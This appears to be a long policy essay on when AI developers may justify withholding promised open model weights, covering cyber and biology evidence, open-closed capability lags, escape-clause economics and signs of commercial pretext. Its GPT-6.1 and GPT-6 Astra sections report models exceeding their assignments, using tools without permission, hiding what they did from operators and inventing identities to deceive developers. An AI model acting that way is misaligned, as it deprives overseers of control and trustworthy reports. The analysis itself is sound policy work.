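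Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only about nine people finished, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance.

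The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, or about a trained biologist who is missing one step. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A developer that treated failing to rule out a danger as the same as finding one could withhold nearly any model.

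### Evidence from hacking

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its small, weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

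GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

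The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are much closer to what an attacker could do with the weights than to what a paying customer could do.

Neither Astra model is open, but open models have also become useful to attackers. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser appear in its public code before the update reaches users. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, gave such fixes to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

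Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, doubts that such abilities lead to disaster. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. GLM-5.3, a comparable model, had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of change. He expected existing trends to accelerate, with more incidents but no sudden jump. He also points out that finding a browser flaw is only one step in an attack, since the hacker still has to get victims to visit a prepared website.

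By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. Security researchers had disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software during a period some called "Black October", and reports of hacking had risen. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Both the calm of September and the later disclosures are hard to interpret. The calm came after defenders had spent months using Mythos to find flaws, so it is weak evidence about the effects of an open release in April. The surge of disclosures is partly good news, because defenders disclose flaws to get them fixed.

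### Safeguards, recall and the concentration of power

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards at modest cost, and nobody has found a method that reliably prevents this. Advocates of release can reply that safeguards on hosted models fail too, so publishing weights adds only the difference between imperfect safeguards and none. The size of that difference depends on the host. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques for getting past safeguards worked on GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, and determined attackers would try more sophisticated techniques, so the true difference is probably smaller.

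A developer may also be able to keep the dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. They also cite OpenAI's own researchers, who found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering looks least promising for hacking, because attacking and defending a system take such similar skills. Where filtering works, a developer that has promised to release a model can publish a filtered version, and it has much less excuse for publishing nothing.

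A developer cannot recall published weights, but a good objection to withholding them is that this can also do lasting damage. Mark Zuckerberg makes this case in his August 2026 letter for Meta, arguing that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of the best hacking model could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their systems. Power that a few companies gain by keeping their models private might be as hard to take back as published weights.

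This is a good argument against a developer keeping a model entirely to itself. It is weaker against a developer that sells access, as Meta does with Muse Wonder, because many people can then use the model. It still has some force there, since a company or government that controls the servers can cut people off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The argument also assumes that everyone already has the model and has repaired their systems. It applies less to the months before that, when an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine and a hospital has to update thousands.

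Zuckerberg himself leaves room for delay when American laboratories lead by more than a few months, writing that taking extra time to reduce new risks may lead to safer solutions. Otherwise he would have developers give the government unfinished versions of their models, so that engineers can strengthen critical systems before the public release. That would help power grids and banks more than small firms. It would also give the government the most powerful models first, which is in some tension with his worry about concentrated power.

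### What defenders gain from a delay

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest attempt to use a delay for protection. In April 2026, it gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of offering it to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so the head start lasted a little over four months. The account comes from Anthropic and defends its own decision, and finding a flaw protects users only after it is repaired and they install the repair. Still, 10,000 flaws is a large number for defenders to learn about first.

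An obvious objection is that Anthropic chose who counted as a defender. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen reported. The objection matters in practice, since hosted models refused to help Hugging Face in July. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may never appear on a company's list of partners.

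Defenders need capable models, but they do not necessarily need the weights on the first day. A developer can give more defenders access, pay for that access, and relax the filters for people it has checked. If it withholds a model and gives defenders no access, the delay protects people only to the extent that defenders can prepare without the model, so the case for waiting is much weaker. Z.ai gave security partners access during its two-week delay. That is long enough for some testing, but few large organisations can repair much in that time.

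Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, raised a different objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published on June 26. He argued that open models had closed the gap, so one company's restraint no longer mattered. He was probably a little early. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though it thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at its release. GLM-5.3 came out the next month and was much closer. Uren's objection limits how long a delay can help, but a developer can estimate that period.

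### What waiting is worth

Suppose publishing a model would bring the public 2 units of benefit a month, while misuse would cause 5 units of harm a month until defences are ready at month 6 and none after that. Publishing at once produces 12 units of benefit and 30 of harm in those six months. Waiting until month 6 gives up that benefit but avoids the harm, for a net gain of 30 − 12 = 18 units.

Now suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model at month 2. From then on, people get the benefits and the harm from the rival's model, whatever the first developer does. Waiting therefore changes only the first two months. It avoids 10 units of harm and gives up 4 of benefit, for a net gain of 6 units.

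The developer may also be unsure that the hazard is real. If its probability is *p*, the expected harm is 5*p* a month, and waiting is better only when 5*p* is greater than 2, so *p* must be above 0.4. In general, the probability has to exceed the monthly benefit divided by the monthly harm. If the possible harm were 500 a month instead of 5, a probability above 0.004 would be enough. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore justify withholding. This also makes the argument easy to abuse, because a developer can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any benefit. The argument needs some evidence for the probability as well as the size of the harm.

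| Situation | Harm avoided by waiting | Benefit lost | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain hazard, defences ready at month 6 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| The same, but a rival publishes at month 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Hazard has a probability of 0.4, no rival | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Certain hazard, but publishing lets defenders finish by month 2 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Certain hazard, and waiting costs people who relied on a promise 1 more a month | 30 | 18 | 12 |

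The fourth row quantifies the defenders' argument. If open access speeds up repairs that much, publishing immediately is better, even though it also helps attackers. Giving defenders private access would be better still, because it would bring the repairs forward without the two months of harm.

The last row adds the losses of people who relied on the promise. With those losses included, waiting is better only if the hazard's probability exceeds 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The promise therefore raises the standard of evidence for waiting, but a probable enough hazard can still justify it. The table should not include the profit a developer would make by keeping the model closed, because a promise to publish rules out profit as a reason for withholding the weights.

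A short delay to gather evidence can be justified at a much lower probability of harm than a long one. Suppose the probability that a hazard is real is 0.3, which is below the 0.4 threshold. Publishing at once brings 12 units of benefit and 9 of expected harm, for a net gain of 3. If the developer instead spends one month on a test that settles whether the hazard is real, there is a 0.7 chance that the model proves safe and the remaining five months bring 10 units of benefit. Otherwise the developer waits until month 6 and gains nothing. The expected gain is 7 units, 4 more than from publishing at once. By the same calculation, a one-month test is worth doing whenever the probability exceeds 0.1.

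The machine-learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, as Zhang recounts. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. These weaknesses make it less useful to delay a release for testing. They also mean that a developer cannot reasonably insist on proof of safety before it keeps its promise, because testing will not provide that proof.

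The units are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure the benefit of open research and the harm of a cyberattack on one scale. The harm from a single successful biological attack could also be far larger than everything else in the table. The calculation still shows which facts matter: how severe the harm is, how likely it is, when defences will be ready, and when someone else will publish an equal model. Researchers have measured the last of these fairly well.

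### The gap between closed and open models

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough forecast of when a rival will release a comparable open model. A developer that withholds the best model in the world can use this lag to estimate how long withholding the weights will keep that capability from people who would misuse it.

| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
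| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

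*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models released at different times using an index designed for that purpose. For each open model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 no open model had beaten that score, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

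Recent tests put leading open-weight models about four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months before on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

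Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5, a closed model about two months older. The earlier analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on published sets and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

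These lags explain why a frontier developer's release matters more than a follower's. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's index with 368, people could download a model that open developers would otherwise need about three months to match, and perhaps six or seven in hacking. In the worked example, waiting is worth 9 units if a rival releases at month 3 and the full 18 if it releases at month 6. On December 1, when Amazon published Ergo, which scored 323, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Unless Ergo has some dangerous skill that a general index misses, its release added very little risk, and safety would have been a weak reason to break a promise to publish it.

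A leading developer's release would also help others produce the next open models sooner, because they could study the weights, fine-tune them and build on them. Each of those developers could then claim that its own model added little risk.

That kind of claim is the weak point of marginal-risk reasoning. If every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, each step looks harmless while the total danger keeps growing. The remedy is to identify which developers take the larger steps. Z.ai looked like a follower because GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it led the models that anyone could download. Its release added much more risk than a comparison with Mythos suggests, because criminals could not freely use Mythos.

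If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, defenders may have until around the middle of 2027 before one can break into a network like Zero Energy. AISI warned in July that past gaps do not predict whether open developers will match the recent jumps in ability, so defenders could have longer.

### What the NTIA found in 2024, and what has changed

In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA studied powerful models with widely available weights, on an order from President Joe Biden. It used the marginal-risk approach and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the models' risks and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access, if the evidence changed.

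The evidence on hacking has changed. In 2024, no model could build a sophisticated attack from start to finish. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first that could, and anyone with enough computing power can now run GLM-5.3. The change in biology is smaller and harder to see. Models answer laboratory questions much better than they did in 2024, but the best controlled trial found no significant benefit to novices, and it tested models that are now well over a year old.

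The government has done part of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted, even though President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in September. The last step is still missing. Zhang notes that governments have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, welcomed the result.

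Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is milder for a developer deciding about one model, because it can delay release for a few months, give defenders access and then publish the weights. A national ban on releasing weights would be harder to justify on the same evidence. It would cover models from trailing developers that add almost no risk, and it would not stop Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models.

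## Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A developer that delays a model for a few months, gives defenders access and then publishes the weights has behaved well if the hazard was real. Usually only the developer can know whether it was. It chose the tests, ran them, and decides how much of the results to publish. It also knows what it expects to earn by selling access, which outsiders can only guess. The people waiting for the weights therefore hear the safety reason from a developer that may profit if they believe it.

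Economists have worked on this kind of problem for almost fifty years, mostly in monetary and trade policy.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government that wants inventions should promise inventors patents. Once the inventions exist, it could help the public more by cancelling the patents and letting everyone use the inventions. Inventors can foresee this, so the promise encourages them only if something stops the government from breaking it.

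A promise of open weights has the same structure. Before the model exists, the promise attracts researchers to the developer and encourages other firms to build tools for the model. Once they have committed themselves, the developer may earn more by keeping the model private. It faces this temptation whether or not it sincerely meant to publish, and in either case it can cite a hazard as its reason for breaking the promise.

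A government can solve time inconsistency by binding itself to a fixed rule, but fixed rules do badly in emergencies. Susanne Lohmann studied a compromise in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government hands interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. Because of the penalty, it would do so only after a severe economic shock. In Lohmann's model, the banker knows this and, when such a shock comes, gives way just enough to prevent an override. The public gets low inflation in ordinary times and some flexibility in emergencies.

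Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments agree to keep tariffs low without knowing which of their industries will later demand protection. An escape clause makes them more willing to sign because it lets them suspend their obligations temporarily when the pressure for protection is severe. But other countries cannot observe how severe the pressure is, so each government is tempted to claim an emergency whenever it is convenient. Rosendorff and Milner concluded that a government must give something up to use the clause, such as by compensating its trading partners. The sacrifice should be large enough to deter routine use but small enough that a government under severe pressure accepts it and stays in the agreement.

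A safety exception in an openness pledge is an escape clause, like those in international agreements. The developer knows things about the hazard that outsiders don't, just as a government knows things about its own politics that other governments don't.

### What an exception should cost

Suppose publishing a promised model would be worth 10 units to the public. The model has a 0.1 probability of being hazardous, in which case publishing it would also do 100 units of harm. Before the release date, only the developer learns whether the model is hazardous. It earns 6 units by keeping the model closed. If it publishes a hazardous model, it bears 5 of the 100 units of harm itself, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

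| Promise | If the model is safe | If the model is hazardous | Expected value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Published, 10 | Published, 10 − 100 = −90 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 |
| With an exception that is free to use | Withheld, 0 | Withheld, 0 | 0 |
| With an exception that costs the developer 8 | Published, 10 | Withheld, 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| With an exception that costs the developer 12 | Published, 10 | Published, −90 | 0 |

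The free exception fails because the developer gains 6 by withholding a safe model and 6 + 5 = 11 by withholding a hazardous one, so it uses the exception every time. If using the exception has a cost between 6 and 11, such as 8, the developer withholds only hazardous models. Above 11 it never uses the exception, and the promise is unconditional in practice.

The expected value of 9 excludes the 8-unit cost, which the developer pays one time in ten. If those 8 units are wasted, the expected value falls by 0.8, to 8.2. If the developer pays them to firms that relied on the promise, the money is only transferred, and the expected value stays at 9.

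The model also shows that outsiders learn more from a developer citing safety when using the exception lowers the developer's payoff. If using it doesn't lower the payoff, the developer cites safety whether or not its AI model is hazardous, so people who thought the probability of a hazard was 0.1 should still think so after the announcement. If using it lowers the payoff by 8, outsiders can conclude that the AI model is hazardous, because a developer with a safe one would have published it.

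Developers are seldom certain whether a model is hazardous. Suppose that after testing, this one thinks the model is hazardous with probability *r*. It withholds the model if the 6 it earns by doing so, plus the 5*r* of expected harm it avoids, exceeds the cost. Withholding is better for the public when 100*r* exceeds 10, that is, when *r* is above 0.1. A cost of 6.5 makes the developer's threshold 0.1 too. With a cost of 10, it would publish a model that it thought 70 percent likely to be hazardous. The cost should therefore be only slightly more than the profit from staying closed. This supports the earlier worry that large payments to disappointed users could push a developer into a dangerous release.

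Setting the cost is hard because only the developer knows the profit, which can change. If the closed model earns 20 instead of 6, a cost of 8 won't deter the developer. A cost tied to the closed model's revenue would rise with its earnings, though developers can reduce that cost by attributing revenue to other products.

A worse problem arises if the developer bears none of the harm. It then gains 6 by withholding either a safe model or a hazardous one, so no cost of using the exception can make it withhold only the hazardous one. It will use the exception in both cases if the cost is below 6 and in neither if the cost is above 6. Developers who release weights openly may come close to this position, since misuse on private machines is hard to trace and standard open-source licences disclaim liability.

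Someone other than the developer then has to check whether the hazard exists, though this independent verifier need not be perfect. Suppose the developer may withhold only with the verifier's approval, and the verifier fails to confirm a share *a* of real hazards and wrongly confirms a share *b* of imaginary ones. The expected value is then 9 × (1 − *a* − *b*). If the verifier misses one real hazard in ten and confirms two imaginary ones in ten, the expected value is 6.3. If it approves every request, the expected value is 0, the same as under the free exception.

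### Signs of pretext

No AI developer has yet made a pledge with a costly exception and an independent verifier, so outsiders have to judge by other evidence. A real hazard should change what the developer does, and often what it earns, whereas a pretext mostly leaves its business as it was. Five signs follow from this:

- The reason appears only after the market changes. Developers find hazards by testing, so they should be able to date a hazard to a test. It is suspicious if they first mention one when the closed model begins to sell well.
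- The developer does not show its evidence. Some details would help attackers, but overall scores, a comparison with open models and the names of outside testers seldom would.
- Paid access continues unchanged. Attackers can sometimes get past the filters on a hosted model, so a worried developer should tighten its paid service too.
- Weaker models stay closed as well. If the danger lies in what the newest model can do, it gives no reason to withhold older models that cannot do it.
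- The developer gives no date or condition for reopening. Hazards fade as defences improve and other developers publish comparable models, but a commercial advantage can last much longer.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Continued sales, for example, are weak evidence of a commercial motive on their own, because safeguards stay in place on a hosted model but may not on published weights. It matters more whether the developer gave anything up. OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

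A developer that knows these signs could try to avoid them. Naming a date is easy, since the developer can always postpone again. Outsiders should give more weight to conduct that costs the developer sales, for the same reason that a costly exception works.

### GPT-2, gpt-oss and Muse Spark

The table applies the signs to three models that developers withheld at first.

| Sign | GPT-2, February 2019 | gpt-oss, July 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
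|---|---|---|---|
| Reason came after the market changed | No | Possibly; rivals were releasing strong open models | Partly; Meta had already moved towards closed models, but it documented the test result in April |
| Evidence not shown | Partly; the harms were conjecture, but outsiders could study a smaller version | Not shown in July, published with the model in August | Shown, and it points both ways |
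| Paid access unchanged | Nothing on sale | This model was not on sale | No; Meta added safeguards to its own service |
| Weaker models closed too | No | Yes; GPT-3 was still closed | Partly; Llama 4 Behemoth was closed, other Llama models were open |
| No date or condition for reopening | Partly; OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy in six months | Yes | Yes |

The GPT-2 case shows the fewest signs of a commercial motive. OpenAI overestimated the danger, but its concern may have been sincere, and it had no paid version of the model to protect. Critics suspected that it wanted publicity, which would also be a private advantage, but none of the five signs would reveal that motive.

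The signs would have misled people about gpt-oss. When OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025, it gave neither evidence nor a new date, so The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) was a fair headline at the time. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research on the model, explained the caution by writing, "This one can't be deprecated." The weights came out twenty-five days later, along with evidence of the testing. OpenAI may also have welcomed the extra time to compare its model with its rivals' models, but twenty-five days was probably too short to improve it much. A missing date is a weak sign on the day of an announcement, but it becomes much stronger if several months pass without one.

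The evidence on Muse Spark is the most mixed. Meta's safeguards and April test report make it unlikely that the company invented the hazard, but Wang explained the decision to withhold the weights late, and an open model had done about as well as Muse Spark in the biological tests. Meta also never said what would have to change before it could publish the weights.

Meta's later conduct leaves it unclear whether it kept the model closed for safety or commercial reasons. In August it promised to open version 1.2, a successor to that model. If the April finding had been decisive, something about the hazard should have changed by then. Other developers had published stronger open models in the meantime, which lowered the marginal risk. Meta pointed to extra safety training, which is a weaker answer because users can remove it from open weights. It also had business reasons to return to openness.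 Most likely, the hazard was real, but Meta would not have kept the weights private for that reason alone.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had not promised to publish the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the cancellation is a useful comparison because paying customers did not get the model either. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story earlier that day. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and it had planned to launch the model in October.

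The hazard this time was the model's own behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes tests in which the model used outside tools and exceeded its assignment without asking permission. It also hid from its operators what it had and had not done. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on its predecessor in some areas but had fallen short on "scope and authorization". She described a trade-off in which a model trained to stay strictly within its instructions may give up too easily.

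The cancellation shows few signs of pretext. OpenAI named the faults, tied them to tests, and lost sales by cancelling. In the terms of the worked example, it gave up most of the 6 that a developer usually keeps when it withholds weights. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) finds unconvincing the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to make its technology look powerful, because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI had reason to care about investors because it was preparing for an expected stock-market listing, as Axios had reported in August in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

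OpenAI gave up less than the word "cancelled" suggests. It said it would build later versions on the same base model, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay. The successor's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout, although it had related faults. Jackson notes that, on the day of the cancellation, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

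It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully fixed the faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and had about the same results on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. This is a failure to communicate with the user, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The new models' failures may have been milder, but outsiders could not compare them directly because they had never been able to use GPT-6.1 Astra.

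OpenAI also had an unusually strong interest in caution. An agent that deceives its operator harms the developer's own customers, who know whom to blame. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists other incidents the company was answering for by then. Its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI therefore bore a large share of the likely harm, as in the case where a costly exception works. When criminals misuse published weights, the victims are mostly strangers, and nobody may trace the harm to the developer. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI believed its safety reason in September 2026, but weaker evidence that it would be as candid about a promised open model.

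Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and a competitor may be less careful. Kate Devlin, a professor of artificial intelligence and society at King's College London, similarly complained that companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. A regulator that checked only proposed releases would fix half the problem, because someone also has to check a developer's reasons for withholding a model it promised to release.

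### When both reasons are true

A safety reason can be sound even if the developer profits from it, so profit alone does not make it a pretext. Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public in April 2026, and the restriction kept a valuable model out of its rivals' hands. But tests by AISI and the thousands of flaws that defenders found with the model showed that the hazard was real. Nearly every leading developer sells access to its models, so a rule that treated profit as proof of bad faith would condemn all of them, including any whose model was truly dangerous.

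The objection is right about whether a developer may withhold. On Raz's account, a promise to publish rules out profit as a reason for breaking it, but the developer may still welcome the profit. Withholding is justified if the hazard would justify it to someone with no stake in the outcome.

Profit still affects how much evidence outsiders should ask for. A developer that loses money by withholding a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has already given some evidence that its reason is safety. Without that evidence, a developer that gains money by withholding should expect to show its tests to someone independent. Admitting the commercial interest also helps. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, which annoyed researchers but let them judge the safety argument knowing the commercial motive.

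Safety and commercial motives are easiest to tell apart when the hazard fades, because the safety reason disappears but the profit from staying closed may continue. OpenAI published GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and gpt-oss after finishing its tests. If a developer instead finds a new reason to wait each time the old one no longer applies, it is probably making an opportunistic reversal, even if its first reason was sound.

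## Writing the conditions for withholding into the promise

A developer can list the acceptable reasons for delay when it makes its promise, which makes it harder to find new ones later. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have so far left a safety exception of this kind out of their pledges, but the genome and patent cases suggest what one should contain.

### Defining the hazard

The clause needs a trigger that people outside the company can check. The botulinum team's condition, an effective antitoxin, met that standard, but Moderna's did not, because the company left "pandemic" undefined. For a model, the trigger can name a severe outcome, such as an attack that kills many people, and the tests that show whether the model would substantially help someone cause it.

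The hacking tests in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its rules for severe risks, show how specific a trigger can be. Testers start with simple puzzles, each with one target and few defences. If a model solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, with ten attempts allowed at each, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and does not deploy the model until testers have tried it on harder tasks. The high rating stands if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert. A tester with access to the model can establish whether it has crossed these cut-offs, even if people disagree about where they should be.

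The tests also have to cover the modified copies that attackers would make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a safety test of a released model reveals little about these copies, which may have lost the original's safeguards. Testers should therefore fine-tune the model themselves to try to make it as dangerous as they can. Meta already plans to do this before it releases weights.

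The trigger should also cover marginal risk, because secrecy achieves little when similar material is public, as it was with the NIH's summary data. The clause should permit withholding only if the model gives clearly more help than any open model on the same tests, by a stated margin. With a margin of ten points, Meta could have withheld Muse Spark over its chemical scores, where it led the best open model by 13.4 points, but not over its biological scores, where it trailed, although biology was the risk Wang singled out.

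### Who decides, and on what evidence

An outside board could reconsider its advice on the H5N1 papers, but nobody had that role under Moderna's pledge. An AI developer should therefore name an independent verifier in the pledge, before anyone knows the test results. The verifier needs access to the unfiltered model, a fee that does not depend on its findings, and a fixed term so the developer cannot dismiss it during a review.

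The clause also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. If the weights are then released automatically, a slow review could put a dangerous model on the internet permanently. If they stay private, the developer gains by submitting the model for review late. A reasonable compromise is to let the verifier extend the deadline once, and to cancel the exception if the developer caused the delay.

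The developer should announce the review on the day it requests one, so that people stop spending money in reliance on the promise. The verifier should publish its findings once it decides, so that outsiders do not have to wait months to check them, as they did in the botulinum toxin case.

### What the developer may hold back

A confirmed hazard should let the developer withhold only the dangerous part. The NIH's 2018 rule, which let institutions keep only sensitive studies closed, is a better precedent than its blanket closure in 2008. A developer could similarly publish a smaller model, or one trained without the hazardous material, if either avoids the danger.

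The developer should also arrange a substitute in advance for people who were counting on the full model. Nobody had done this for the H5N1 papers. *Beyond the Binary* suggests two forms of controlled access. In a verified-access programme, researchers apply to download the weights, much as they apply for data from the NIH's dbGaP database or the UK Biobank, and only those with the right credentials are approved. In a sandbox, people run and study the model on someone else's system without receiving the weights. The sandbox is safer because any downloaded copy can leak.

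Neither option helps much unless it fits the work people had planned. Celera's download limit shut out people who studied the whole genome. The dictation start-up could not use a sandbox for hospital records, but it could use a verified download if the programme admits companies as well as researchers.

### How the exception ends, and what it costs

Permission to withhold a model should expire unless the developer justifies it again, just as genome laboratories' claims to a region of the genome lapsed after a year. Ninety days would be a suitable term for a model, because how it compares with open models can change within a quarter.

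An AI developer should also risk losing something when it uses the exception. A genome centre that withheld data lost future work. An AI developer could instead pay a deposit when it asks for a review, and lose it if the verifier does not confirm the hazard.

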